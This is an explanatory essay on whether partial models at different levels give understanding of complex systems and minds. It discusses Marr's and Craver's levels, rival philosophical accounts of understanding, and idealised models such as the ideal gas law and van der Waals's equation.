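# Can partial models at different levels give understanding of complex systems and minds?

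## What are a complex system, a model and a level, and what is in dispute?

A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can work out its behaviour by studying each part separately. Brains, cells, economies and large computer programs are examples. No scientist can hold every detail of such a system in mind, so scientists study it through models, which are equations, diagrams, programs or physical objects used in its place. Each model covers a few features and omits the rest. Someone who studies memory in mice may use one model of a single nerve cell, another of how a brain region stores a map of a maze, and a third of the problem a mouse has to solve to find its way around.

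Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a collection of models like that amounts to understanding the mouse's memory, let alone its mind. The disagreement is partly about substance and partly a result of people in this debate using the word "level" in at least four senses.

### Systems, models and mechanisms

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system complex when it has many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". The behaviour of the whole is hard to infer even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon meant this as a practical claim. He thought an "in-principle reductionist", who holds that the parts and their laws determine everything about the whole, could also be a "pragmatic holist", who studies the whole in its own terms because the derivation is too hard.

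What counts as a part also depends on the research. Some biologists treat the cell as the elementary unit, while others use a protein molecule or a single amino acid within a protein. Astronomers sometimes treat a whole galaxy as elementary. Simon remarked that scientists who do this "usually get away with it" if they are careful.

A model stands in for something else, called its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car that engineers put in a wind tunnel to learn how air flows around the real car. The wooden car is a partial model, one that represents only some features of its target. It has the real car's shape but not its material, so the engineers use it to draw conclusions only about matters that depend on shape. Even then, a measurement may not scale up simply. An engineer cannot calculate a ship's water resistance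 by multiplying that of a 1:100 model by a hundred, because the relation between the two is nonlinear and complicated, and has to be studied separately. So a model is of little use to someone who doesn't know which conclusions carry over to the target, and how.

Models can leave things out or make false assumptions, and many do both. The textbook model of the solar system gives the position of each planet over time and omits nearly everything else about it, such as its colour and chemistry. These omissions make the model incomplete but not false. The model also treats the planets as perfect spheres, which they aren't. An idealisation is an assumption like this one, which scientists know to be false and keep on purpose.

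Scientists often build models to explain things. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, treat explanations as answers to "why" questions, and sometimes to "how" questions. Their example is a bushfire. "Lightning started it" and "a discarded match started it" compete, since it is very unlikely that both did. But a person can accept both "lightning started it" and "climate change has made extreme weather more common", and knowing both tells them more about the fire than knowing only one. What-if questions, which are closely related, concern what would have happened if something had been different, for instance if the same lightning had struck after a wet spring. Much of the later argument about understanding is about what-if questions.

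In biology and neuroscience, an explanation often describes a mechanism, which is a set of parts organised so that their activities together produce a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses the greenhouse effect as an example. The parts are the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. The sun emits mostly visible and ultraviolet light, which passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth. The warmed Earth emits infrared radiation, which carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases absorb, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. The arrangement matters as much as the parts, since the same gases sealed in tanks underground would not warm the Earth. By contrast, the mass of a heap of sand is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged, so there is no mechanism that produces it.

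### Four senses of "level"

A level of description is a choice of which entities and quantities to use in describing a system. A physicist can describe the air in a bottle by the position and velocity of every molecule, or by its temperature, pressure and density. Most people would call the first description "lower" than the second, and would also call cells lower than brains and physics lower than psychology, but these comparisons don't all rank things on the same scale.

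The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), proposes three questions to ask anyone who uses the word "level": what sort of thing they are sorting into levels, what makes one thing higher than another, and what puts two things on the same level. The answers depend on how the person is using the word.

Sometimes people use levels to sort sciences. The classic version, usually called the layer cake, is a 1958 proposal by the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018). It has six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Each layer has its own science, and everything in one layer consists of things from the layer directly below. Real science is much messier. Cognitive neuroscientists study everything from ions to the behaviour of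 whole animals. Blood is supposed to belong with the tissues, one step above cells, yet it contains water and vitamins that were never part of any blood cell. Two scientists can also study the same kind of object but divide it into different parts. In Craver's example, Camillo Golgi stained nerve cells to see their shape, while Alan Hodgkin measured the currents across their membranes, so they would have given very different lists of a cell's parts.

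Levels can also be ranked by size, but this ranking doesn't match the ranking of sciences. Astrophysicists study objects far larger than any economy, yet astrophysics is not usually considered a higher-level science than economics. Ranking by size also places puffins and porcupines at roughly the same level, which is true but not very informative.

In the third sense, which Craver thinks matters most for explanation in neuroscience and biology, one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a component in the mechanism for what the other does. The standard example has four levels. At the top level, a rodent finds its way through a maze. One component of the mechanism for this is the hippocampus, a brain region that forms a map of the surroundings. Part of how it forms the map is that connections between its nerve cells grow stronger with use, and part of how they grow stronger is that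 a particular receptor molecule in the cell membrane becomes active.

William Bechtel, another philosopher of neuroscience, defines these levels in much the same way. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he insists that a level consists of the "working parts", the ones whose operations produce the phenomenon, and that these may differ in size. On both accounts, levels of this kind exist only within a given mechanism. So the question of whether a receptor in a mouse's hippocampus is at the same level as a valve in a car engine has no answer, and neuroscientists don't need one.

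In Craver's fourth sense, which he calls levels of realisation, two levels are two descriptions of the same thing rather than a whole and its parts, and one description holds because the other does. Confusing these levels with the other kinds leads to mistakes, and Craver takes an example from an early edition of the Betty Crocker cookbook. According to the cookbook, a microwave oven makes the molecules in soup move, and the molecules then rub together and heat the soup by friction. But the motion of the molecules is the heat of the soup under another description, so it does not cause the heat. By contrast, things of very different sizes often affect each other, as when a five-millimetre louse attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale. So whether one level can act on another depends on the kind of level.

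Some philosophers would rather drop the word "level". Robertson and Wilson cite Markus Eronen, who thinks the more specific notions of scale and composition serve better, and Angela Potochnik, who rejects the whole framework of levels. Craver thinks attempts to drop the word have about as much chance of success as a campaign against metaphors of weight. He advises keeping it and saying each time which sense is meant.

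### Marr's three levels

The best-known levels in the study of minds are those of the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that understanding any machine that processes information requires answering three sets of questions about it. He introduced them with the example of a supermarket cash register.

Marr's top level describes what the machine does and why. His example is a cash register, and he asks why it should add prices rather than multiply them. His answer is that addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying something and returning it for a refund should leave the customer where they started. These expectations correspond to rules of arithmetic that, Marr says, together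 define addition.

Strictly speaking, these rules don't quite single out addition. A register that combined two prices *a* and *b* into the cube root of *a*³ + *b*³ would satisfy all of them, and would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item. If prices come in whole cents, addition becomes the only option once we add the rule that a one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent. Marr's point still holds, because the case for addition rests on facts about shopping, not on anything inside the machine. He calls this kind of account a computational theory.

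The middle level is how the machine does it, which includes a notation for numbers and a procedure for working on them. With ordinary digits, the procedure is the one children learn at school. To add $2.75 and $1.50, you start at the right, where 5 and 0 make 5. Then 7 and 5 make 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then 2, 1 and the carried 1 make 4, and the total is $4.25. A different notation would need a different procedure, and it would also change which properties of a number are easy to see. Ordinary digits make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse.

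The lowest level is the physical device. Gears, transistors, or a child with a pencil can all carry out the same digit-and-carry procedure. Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays perfect noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe).

We keep the three apart because we use them to answer different questions. For example, the total stays the same when a cashier rings up the milk before the bread because addition gives the same result in either order. A patient engineer could confirm this for one register from its full wiring diagram, but the diagram wouldn't explain why a register made of gears behaves the same way.

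The machine's procedure, rather than any fact about addition, explains why longer numbers take longer to add. The machine works one column at a time, so nine digits need about three times as many steps as three. A machine that counted up one cent at a time would slow down in a different pattern, taking 150 steps to add $1.50. Timing and errors are therefore evidence about procedure, and Marr relied on such evidence in his own work. Experiments on human perception convinced him and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first procedure for matching the images from the two eyes, but their theory of what the matching has to achieve did not change.

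If someone asks why the register stopped working when a customer spilled a drink on it, the answer involves water and electrical contacts, but not arithmetic or the carrying rule.

Marr thought questions about vision divide in the same way. The coloured patch that lingers after a person stares at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical workings of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The flipping must involve some network in the brain with two stable states, but Marr doubted that anyone would be satisfied with an explanation that left out the drawing's two equally good interpretations as a solid object.

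He described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware limits the choice of procedure. In a brain, for example, connections take few resources and outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, which favours procedures that do many things at once. But each level still leaves a wide choice at the others.

In Craver's terms, Marr's three levels are levels of realisation. All three describe the whole cash register at work. A transistor is a part of the register but not of addition, so moving down Marr's list does not mean moving from large things to small ones.

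The number of levels isn't fixed at three, either. The scheme was first stated in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), with four "nearly independent" levels. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio proposed adding two more on top, one for how an organism learns its abilities and one for how its species evolved the capacity to learn. He also printed an objection from his colleague Joel Leibo, who could not see how to add them without changing what "level" means. Leibo seems to have been right, because an account of how a machine came to be the way it is isn't another description of what it is doing now.

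### The dispute

Marr thought that many kinds of complex system, not only those that process information, need several kinds of explanation. Physicists describe the temperature and pressure of a gas in terms of those quantities, without writing an equation for every particle. They then try to show that this description is consistent in principle with a description of the particles. Marr wrote that to understand a developing embryo, a set of metabolic pathways, a large computer program or a nervous system fully, one must likewise be ready for different kinds of explanation at different levels, "linked, at least in principle, into a cohesive whole", even where nobody can work out the links in complete detail.

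Some people dispute this and hold that only a full account of the parts and their interactions gives understanding of a complex system. They see higher-level descriptions as conveniences for people who can't handle the full account, and think that someone who has only those descriptions doesn't yet understand the system.

Others hold that the real explanation is found at one level, and that work at other levels matters mainly because it helps to find that explanation. They disagree about which level it is, and some neuroscientists choose the molecular one. Marr gave some priority to the computational level, though how much is disputed.

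The remaining answer, pluralism, is that several partial models at different levels can together be enough. Each helps answer questions that the others leave open, and none replaces the rest. Pluralists disagree about how closely the models have to fit together. Robertson and Wilson contrast people who think in terms of levels, and expect some definite relation between one level and the next, with people who are content to use many models and leave open whether the models connect in any interesting way. Marr's phrase about a cohesive whole puts him in the first group.

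The parties don't always mean the same thing by "understanding" either. Some mean knowing the right explanation and others mean being able to reason correctly about the system, and a person could have much of one with little of the other.

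## Is understanding knowing an explanation or being able to reason with a model?

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science wrote little about understanding, though they wrote a great deal about explanation. Carl Hempel, whose *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) dominated the field, regarded understanding as psychological. An explanation that satisfies one person can leave another baffled, and people have found plenty of false explanations satisfying. Hempel wanted a theory of what makes an explanation correct, and he saw no place in it for how anyone feels.

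The philosopher Henk de Regt agrees that the feeling varies from person to person, but thinks "understanding" also refers to achievements that other people can check. Scientists understand a theory when they can use it, and understand a phenomenon when they have an adequate explanation of it. Neither requires an "aha" feeling. An experienced engineer may explain a fault correctly while feeling nothing in particular, and a student may have the "aha" and then fail the exam.

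### How far can people trust the feeling?

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people's feeling of understanding matches their actual understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their method. They taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

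Participants also re-rated their original understanding along the way. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski 2009) reports that the ratings dropped strongly each time and that many participants were shocked at how little they knew. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

People overrated their ability to explain how things like zippers work much more than their knowledge of facts (the capitals of countries), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (the plots of films), so the effect isn't just general overconfidence.

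Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes, one of which involves levels. Someone who understands that the brakes stop the car may assume that they also understand the brake lines and brake pads. The other suggested causes are that people mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it, that an explanation has no obvious end, and that people rarely have to give one. Everyday language may add to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio.

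Ylikoski suspects that scientists are prone to the same illusion. He found hardly any research on this, but his reasons are plausible. Rozenblit and Keil's participants eventually saw an expert's explanation to compare with their own, but a scientist working on an open problem has none. Journals give detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which authors often leave vague. Researchers also rely on colleagues in other specialities, whose understanding they can't test and who have reasons to overstate it.

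All of this supports Hempel's distrust of the feeling of understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding itself is subjective. The experiments only make sense if there is a fact about how well someone understands a zipper, and the person can be wrong about it.

### Understanding as correct what-if reasoning

If the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, we can look instead at what people can do. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015) argue in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* that understanding a phenomenon means being able to make correct what-if inferences about it. A person who understands it can tell what would have happened if things had been different, what would happen if someone changed them now, and how to bring about a change they want. By this standard, anyone who knows the carry-the-one procedure understands something about Marr's cash register, because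 they can say how much longer it would take to add nine-digit prices.

The inferences have to be correct, so understanding is factive (it requires truth). It also comes in degrees, and someone understands better the more correct inferences they can make and the more precise those inferences are, although some matter more than others. People understand particular aspects of a thing rather than the whole. Someone may be able to say why a city is segregated rather than mixed, but not why it is segregated along one street rather than another.

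On Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, understanding is not a state of mind, though they grant that a good mental model may be a precondition for it. Teachers find out whether a pupil understands something by asking questions, and they would judge any model in the pupil's head by the answers too.

On this view, a scientist who reasons with a model does part of the reasoning outside the head. Using the model makes the scientist spell out assumptions, makes the reasoning more reliable, and allows some inferences that nobody could make unaided. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the system that understands is the scientist and the model together.

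Their example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which represents a city as a checkerboard. Agents of two kinds, A and B, occupy some of the squares, and an agent who is unhappy with its neighbours moves to an empty one. If everyone wants to be in the majority, the two kinds will clearly separate. The outcome is much harder to predict if the agents only want to avoid being in a small minority, for example less than a third of their neighbourhood.

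A single row of eight agents, perfectly mixed at the start, is enough to show how this works. An agent's neighbours are the one or two agents directly beside it, and it is unhappy only if fewer than a third of them are of its own kind. One neighbour of its own kind is therefore enough to keep it in place. Only unhappy agents move, and the leftmost always goes first. It squeezes in at the nearest spot beside one of its own kind and the others close the gap, so the row needs no empty squares.

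| Move | Who moves | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody | A B A B A B A B |
| 1 | The A at the left end, past one B | B A A B A B A B |
| 2 | The B now at the left end, past two As | A A B B A B A B |
| 3 | The A in fifth place, past one B to its right | A A B B B A A B |
| 4 | The B at the right end, past two As | A A B B B B A A |

Everyone is now content, so the moving stops. Each agent wanted a third of its neighbours to be like it, and on average three quarters of them are. The agents' wishes didn't make this inevitable, since the row A A B B A A B B is more mixed and would also have satisfied everyone. But the agents moved one at a time, each looking only at its own neighbours, and didn't reach that row.

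Suppose that after the fourth move all eight agents stop caring who lives next to them. What happens to the row?

Nothing happens, because nobody has a reason to move. If they had stopped caring before the first move, the row would have stayed perfectly mixed. So in this model, tolerance prevents segregation if it comes early enough, but doesn't undo it. This is the kind of what-if inference Kuorikoski and Ylikoski have in mind, and few people would make it by thinking about cities in general.

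Kuorikoski and Ylikoski distinguish understanding a model from understanding something with it. Understanding a model means knowing how its results change when its assumptions change, which people learn by playing with it. Other researchers have done this extensively with Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. They found that segregation survives most changes to the size of the neighbourhood, the agents' preferences and the supply of housing, but that certain neighbourhood structures, kinds of preference or rates of random error can prevent it.

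Understanding Detroit with the model takes more, because Schelling's board leaves out known causes of segregation: differences in income, discrimination by lenders and estate agents, and where the jobs are. A sociologist therefore needs independent reasons to think that mild preferences matter much in Detroit, and even then the model doesn't show how much. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski imagine a sociologist who starts to see Schelling's mechanism behind every segregated neighbourhood, and they warn that someone fluent with a model can easily mistake that fluency for knowledge of the city. This mistake is another form of the illusion of explanatory depth, one that only people with models can have.

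They also think that adding every missing detail would often make a model worse. A perfectly realistic simulation of Detroit might be so hard to handle that its users could answer fewer what-if questions with it, and the few dependencies that matter most might be harder to see. If they are right, partial models are more than a concession to human limits, though they are partly that, since a being with a much larger memory could handle the bigger model.

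### Intelligibility

De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to particular scientists if it has qualities that help them use it, so understanding depends on the scientists as well as the explanation. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) restate this criterion and try it out on nine disciplines in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*.

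The reason for this demand is that to explain anything with a theory, a scientist has to build a model of the case at hand, which means deciding what to leave out and what to approximate. The theory doesn't determine those decisions, so a scientist with no feel for it will make them badly.

De Regt offers a test of intelligibility that anyone can apply. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations. The test is his answer to Hempel's problem, which may seem to return because intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and training. For example, someone who thinks of the air in a sealed bottle as moving molecules can see that heating the air makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. That person may not be able to say by how much. Chemists constantly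 reason like this when they picture where the electrons of two molecules are likely to be to judge whether the two can bond.

Passing the test is enough to show that a theory is intelligible, but failing it doesn't show that the theory is unintelligible. Other tests may suit other fields better.

The criterion came from the history of physics and fits neuroscience awkwardly, because neuroscientists have many models and almost no fundamental theories. As de Regt and colleagues report, the philosophers Daniel Kostić and Kareem Khalifa (2025) therefore proposed replacing "theory" with "representation" in the test, so that it also covers models. De Regt and colleagues similarly revise the criterion itself to require an explanation that involves an intelligible representation of the phenomenon.

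Network models of the brain illustrate the revised test. A "small-world" network has dense local clusters and a few long-range links between them, so a signal can get between any two points in a few steps. Someone who sees that the long-range links keep the routes short can tell, without calculating, that cutting a few of them would slow signals far more than cutting the same number of local ones.

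Even the revised test doesn't suit every science. De Regt and colleagues point out that natural history, the observation of animals and plants, involves little exact calculation, so being able to do without it doesn't show that someone understands the subject.

Because intelligibility depends on skills, two groups can study the same thing and be unable to use each other's work. De Regt and colleagues give the example of river deltas. Some researchers use physics to work out when a fork in a river is stable, while geologists reconstruct how rivers abandoned one channel for another in the distant past. Unstable forks are an important part of how rivers change channels, but researchers recognised this only early in this century, and the two groups still lack a common understanding of the subject. Anyone who hopes to understand a brain through many partial models should expect the same difficulty,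 since a laboratory can have all the right models without any one member being able to reason with more than two of them.

### Understanding as knowledge of explanations

Khalifa's own account bases understanding on knowledge of explanations. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, summarise it in three principles. The "Explanatory Floor" is that understanding why something happens requires having a correct explanation of it. The "Nexus Principle" is that understanding improves as a person gains more correct explanatory information, including information about how the different explanations are related. The "Scientific Knowledge Principle" is that understanding improves as the person's grasp of this information becomes more like scientific knowledge. A scientist with such knowledge has considered the plausible alternative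 explanations, compared them using the best available methods and evidence, and accepted the one that did best, so the resulting belief could not easily have been false.

The Nexus Principle matters most for complex systems, because it implies that knowing how explanations at different levels fit together adds to understanding. Khalifa and colleagues take their example from research on how people think about what might have been. One explanation divides this thinking into stages, in which people imagine an alternative to what happened, work out its consequences, and use the result to plan and learn. Another explains how people do the imagining in terms of the default network, a group of connected brain regions. A student could learn both explanations without realising that the network belongs to the first stage. By the Nexus Principle, that student understands less than one who sees the connection.

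This view differs less from the ability view than it first seems. Khalifa and colleagues note that practically all philosophers agree that someone can have a correct explanation without understanding it, for example by memorizing it, and that such a person lacks some ability to reason. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that the ability rests on knowledge of what depends on what. The student who sees where the default network fits in can also answer an extra what-if question about which stage would suffer if the network were damaged.

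The remaining disagreement is mostly about which kind of reasoning counts. De Regt stresses the reasoning used to build an explanation, Khalifa the reasoning used to test it against rivals, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski the inferences someone can draw once they have it. Two students, for example, might give the same correct account of why a neighbourhood is segregated and answer questions about the neighbourhood equally well. One has weighed the account against explanations based on discrimination and income, while the other believed the only article she read, which happened to be right. Khalifa would say that the first student understands the segregation better, but by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's measure they understand it equally well.

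Khalifa has a point, since the second student would have believed a bad article just as readily. But this looks like a better reason to trust her less about the next neighbourhood than to say she doesn't understand this one.

### Compression

Other accounts hold that understanding requires a mental representation. In *Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one can modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about the thing or act on it effectively. This is close to the ability view, except that Wilkenfeld makes the representation part of understanding itself.

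By 2018 he defined understanding differently, as compression. On this view, a person understands something to the extent that they can produce useful information about it from a short description. For example, someone who knows a rule and a few starting values can work out what another person has to look up in a long table.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain the idea with information theory. Let *L*(*D*) be the number of bits, or binary digits, needed to write down some data *D* as they stand. Let *L*(*M*) be the number needed to write down a model *M*, and *L*(*D*|*M*) the number needed for whatever the model leaves unpredicted. The model compresses the data if

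*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*).

To adapt one of their examples, suppose someone records every hour whether it is raining. That takes 24 bits a day, or 8,760 a year. Then they notice that it rains exactly once a day, for six hours in a row, always finishing by midnight. Now they need to record only the hour at which the rain starts. There are 19 possibilities, which five bits can distinguish, so a year takes 1,825 bits. If stating the rule takes another 1,000, the total is 2,825, less than a third of the original. For a single day, the rule would make the record longer, at 1,005 bits instead of 24. It makes the record shorter from the 53rd day on.

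The example also shows why prediction and compression go together. Anything that a person can predict, they don't have to store.

Some computer scientists have concluded that understanding is compression. Queloz and Beckmann offer a good counterexample. The astronomer Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by writing them in shorthand. Both compress the same data, but only Kepler's laws help anyone work out where Venus will be next month, because they capture patterns in how planets move rather than in how Brahe wrote.

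They define understanding as having a mental model that captures how the parts of a subject relate to each other, which lets people predict the subject and describe it more briefly. This compression is a by-product of understanding and doesn't reliably measure it, even when the shorter version is perfectly accurate. For example, logicians can define "and", "or", "if" and "not" using a single symbol that means "not both". This shrinks the vocabulary but makes statements longer and harder to reason with. "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)".

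Queloz and Beckmann also explain why people prize short, principled accounts. People need to know whom to trust and learn from, and usually can't watch others work for years to find out. It is quicker to ask someone to explain the principle, or to give them a hard case. This favours understanding that people can show in conversation and teach to others. Where only accurate prediction matters, Queloz and Beckmann expect what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. They place large climate models and many of today's neural networks in this category.

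Queloz and Beckmann's main objection to the ability view is that it treats evidence of understanding as understanding itself. Two students can get full marks on the same exam even if one understands the subject and the other has only memorised the answers. They say that competence is how someone performs, while understanding is the organisation of the mind that makes some performances reliable.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can reply that a longer exam would expose the student who memorised the answers, because he will fail on new questions and there is always another "what would happen if" question to ask. Most of the signs of understanding that Queloz and Beckmann list, such as handling hard cases and counterfactuals, are also things that people do. For most practical purposes, the two accounts will agree about who understands what. They disagree only if someone, or something, could answer every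 new question correctly without having anything like a model of the subject.

### Two objections to the ability view

In *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, the philosopher Gabriel Siegel argues that a model can explain something without giving anyone understanding of it. He borrows a story from David Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for someone, who gets a job because of it, meets a partner there, and has children and eventually grandchildren. The statement that Lewis's letter caused the grandchildren to exist is true, and it answers a what-if question, since without the letter they wouldn't exist. But someone who hears only that statement will be puzzled.

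Adding the job, the partner and the children removes the puzzlement. Siegel argues that this can't be just because there is more causal information, since adding the same amount about other things would leave the listener as puzzled as before. For example, one could add that Lewis was impressed by the candidate's dissertation, that the postal service delivered the letter, and that a member of the hiring committee admired Lewis, all of which is also causally relevant. Siegel claims that the family version and the postal version answer equally many what-if questions, so Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can't explain why only the family version helps.

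Siegel also considers whether Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could appeal to stability or precision. The family version doesn't describe a more stable connection, because both versions describe the same chain of events, which a small change could have broken. It also isn't more precise about what it explains. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski do say that some explanations are easier to follow than others, and Siegel thinks this is on the right track. But he holds that this ease has to do with the listener's mind and not with how good the explanation is. In his view, understanding requires grasping the events as leading up to the outcome, the way a reader grasps the events of a story once the ending is clear.

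The claim that the two versions let people answer equally many questions is weak. If the candidate and the partner had already been engaged before the letter, someone who has heard the family version can say that the grandchildren would probably still have existed, while someone who has heard the postal version can't tell. The postal version does cover the case where the post loses the letter, but so does the family version, for anyone who knows that a letter has to arrive before it can get somebody a job. So the family version, with a little common knowledge, supports more inferences about the grandchildren, and the ability view can explain why it is better.

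Siegel is right that a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that the person who receives it understands, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski sometimes write as if it did. But their account attributes understanding to people who use models, so it allows that people can hear a true statement and be able to do very little with it. A weakness of Siegel's own account is that it relies on a basic mental state, grasping events as leading up to an outcome, which he can illustrate but not define. To find out whether someone was in that state, we would presumably have to ask them what-if questions.

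A harder case for the ability view is someone who gets all her answers from a device. Suppose a city planner has a sealed box that correctly answers every question like "What would happen to segregation in Detroit if rents fell by a tenth?" She has no idea how the box works or why its answers are right. If understanding is the ability to make correct what-if inferences, and the scientist and the model count as one system, then the planner and her box seem to understand Detroit better than any sociologist.

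Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that scientists who run simulations built by other people have a very limited understanding of the mechanisms involved. These scientists can't tell what would happen if part of the simulation were different, or which cases it applies to. The same goes for the planner, up to a point, though Kuorikoski and Ylikoski don't discuss such a box. But one could improve the box so that it also answers questions about its own workings and warns the planner when a question is outside its range. We could then no longer defend this reply by naming something that the planner and the box can't do together.

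The other accounts have less trouble here. The planner has no explanation of anything, so she is below Khalifa's Explanatory Floor. She fails de Regt's test because she can't recognize any consequences of the box's model on her own. Failing it isn't conclusive, but nothing else suggests that she finds the model intelligible. Queloz and Beckmann could say that the box may have opaque understanding and that she has none. Ylikoski's earlier paper also contains an answer. He wrote there that predicting and controlling something is not enough for scientific understanding, and that a scientist must also be able to state the principles involved and explain them to others, which the planner can't do.

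A person can understand a system with the help of tools. Nobody can work out in their head what a checkerboard with hundreds of agents will do, and if that disqualified people from understanding segregation, it would disqualify everyone from understanding a brain. The checkerboard differs from the planner's box in what the user knows. Someone who uses the checkerboard knows the rule every agent follows, can change it, and can trace any move to see why it happened, so the computer only saves them labour. The planner's box replaces her reasoning. So the ability view seems right that models can be part of how a person understands, as long as the person understands enough of the model to know why it gives the answers it does and when to stop relying on them.

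It is hard to say how much is enough, and people are bad at judging it in their own case. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that part of the illusion of explanatory depth comes from people believing they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, the planner will probably feel that she understands Detroit. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski propose checking such cases by comparing which what-if questions people can answer correctly with and without the aid, and by seeing whether using it gives them false beliefs about their own abilities.

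## Can models that are incomplete, false or in conflict give understanding?

People have to know what is wrong with a model to know when to stop relying on it. Schelling's checkerboard model omits mortgage lenders, which leaves some questions unanswered. It also idealises families by having all its agents follow the same simple rule about neighbours, which real families don't do. An idealisation like this can produce a wrong answer, which may look just like a right one.

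Omissions can also mislead. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), the ecologist Richard Levins describes a model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients", which is vague but true. If the modeller tries to be more specific by including only zinc and magnesium, the model becomes more detailed but less realistic, because anyone who uses it will infer that nitrogen makes no difference.

### What a false gas law gets right

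The standard example of an idealised model is the ideal gas law:

*PV* = *nRT*.

Here *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas in moles, *T* its temperature above absolute zero, and *R* a constant. The law would be exactly true of a gas whose molecules had no size and did not attract each other, and there is no such gas. Van der Waals's equation corrects for both assumptions:

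(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*.

The constant *b* allows for the space the molecules take up and *a* for the attraction between them. Each gas has its own values.

Suppose a one-litre bottle holds one mole of carbon dioxide, about 44 grams, at 300 kelvin (27 °C). In litres and atmospheres, *R* is 0.0821, and the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.0821 × 300, or 24.6 atmospheres. For carbon dioxide, *b* is about 0.0427 and *a* about 3.59. The molecules leave only 0.9573 litres free, which raises the pressure to 25.7 atmospheres, and their attraction lowers it by 3.6, to 22.1.

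The two errors in the ideal gas law partly cancel. Correcting only for the size of the molecules gives 25.7 atmospheres, which is further from 22.1 than the original answer. So making a model less idealised doesn't always make it more accurate.

How much the remaining error matters depends on the question.

| Question about the carbon dioxide | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals's equation |
|---|---|---|
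| What is the pressure in the one-litre bottle? | 24.6 atm | 22.1 atm |
| How much would it rise if we heated the bottle to 330 kelvin? | 2.5 atm | 2.6 atm |
| What would it be in a ten-litre bottle at 300 kelvin? | 2.46 atm | 2.44 atm |
| What would it be if we squeezed the gas into 0.15 litres at 300 kelvin? | 164 atm | 70 atm |

The ideal gas law is wrong by 2.5 atmospheres about the pressure in the bottle, but only by about 0.1 atmospheres about how much the pressure would rise with heating. For someone who wants to know how these quantities depend on each other, the effect of heating may matter more. The law is badly wrong about the gas at 0.15 litres. It also doesn't predict that carbon dioxide can turn into a liquid or that it behaves differently from helium.

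Van der Waals's equation is also false. If we squeeze the gas from 0.15 litres to 0.11, still at 300 kelvin, the equation implies that its pressure falls by roughly one atmosphere. In reality, a gas's pressure stays the same while it condenses into liquid. Physicists correct the equation here with a separate rule from James Clerk Maxwell, as Spagnesi describes in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*.

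### What are idealisations for?

If physicists keep using a law they know to be false, it presumably helps them in a way that a truer one wouldn't. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks an idealisation marks something that makes no difference to what we want to explain. When a baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts also make the glass vibrate, but the window would have broken without them, so an explanation can leave the shouts out. Similarly, when physicists assume that molecules don't attract each other, an informed reader can tell that attraction makes no difference to what they are explaining.

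This fits the ten-litre bottle, where attraction lowers the pressure by only 0.04 atmospheres. In the one-litre bottle it lowers the pressure by 3.6 atmospheres, so the law is wrong there about something that makes a difference. A defender of Strevens could reply that the law explains only why the pressure is in the twenties, and that attraction makes no difference to that.

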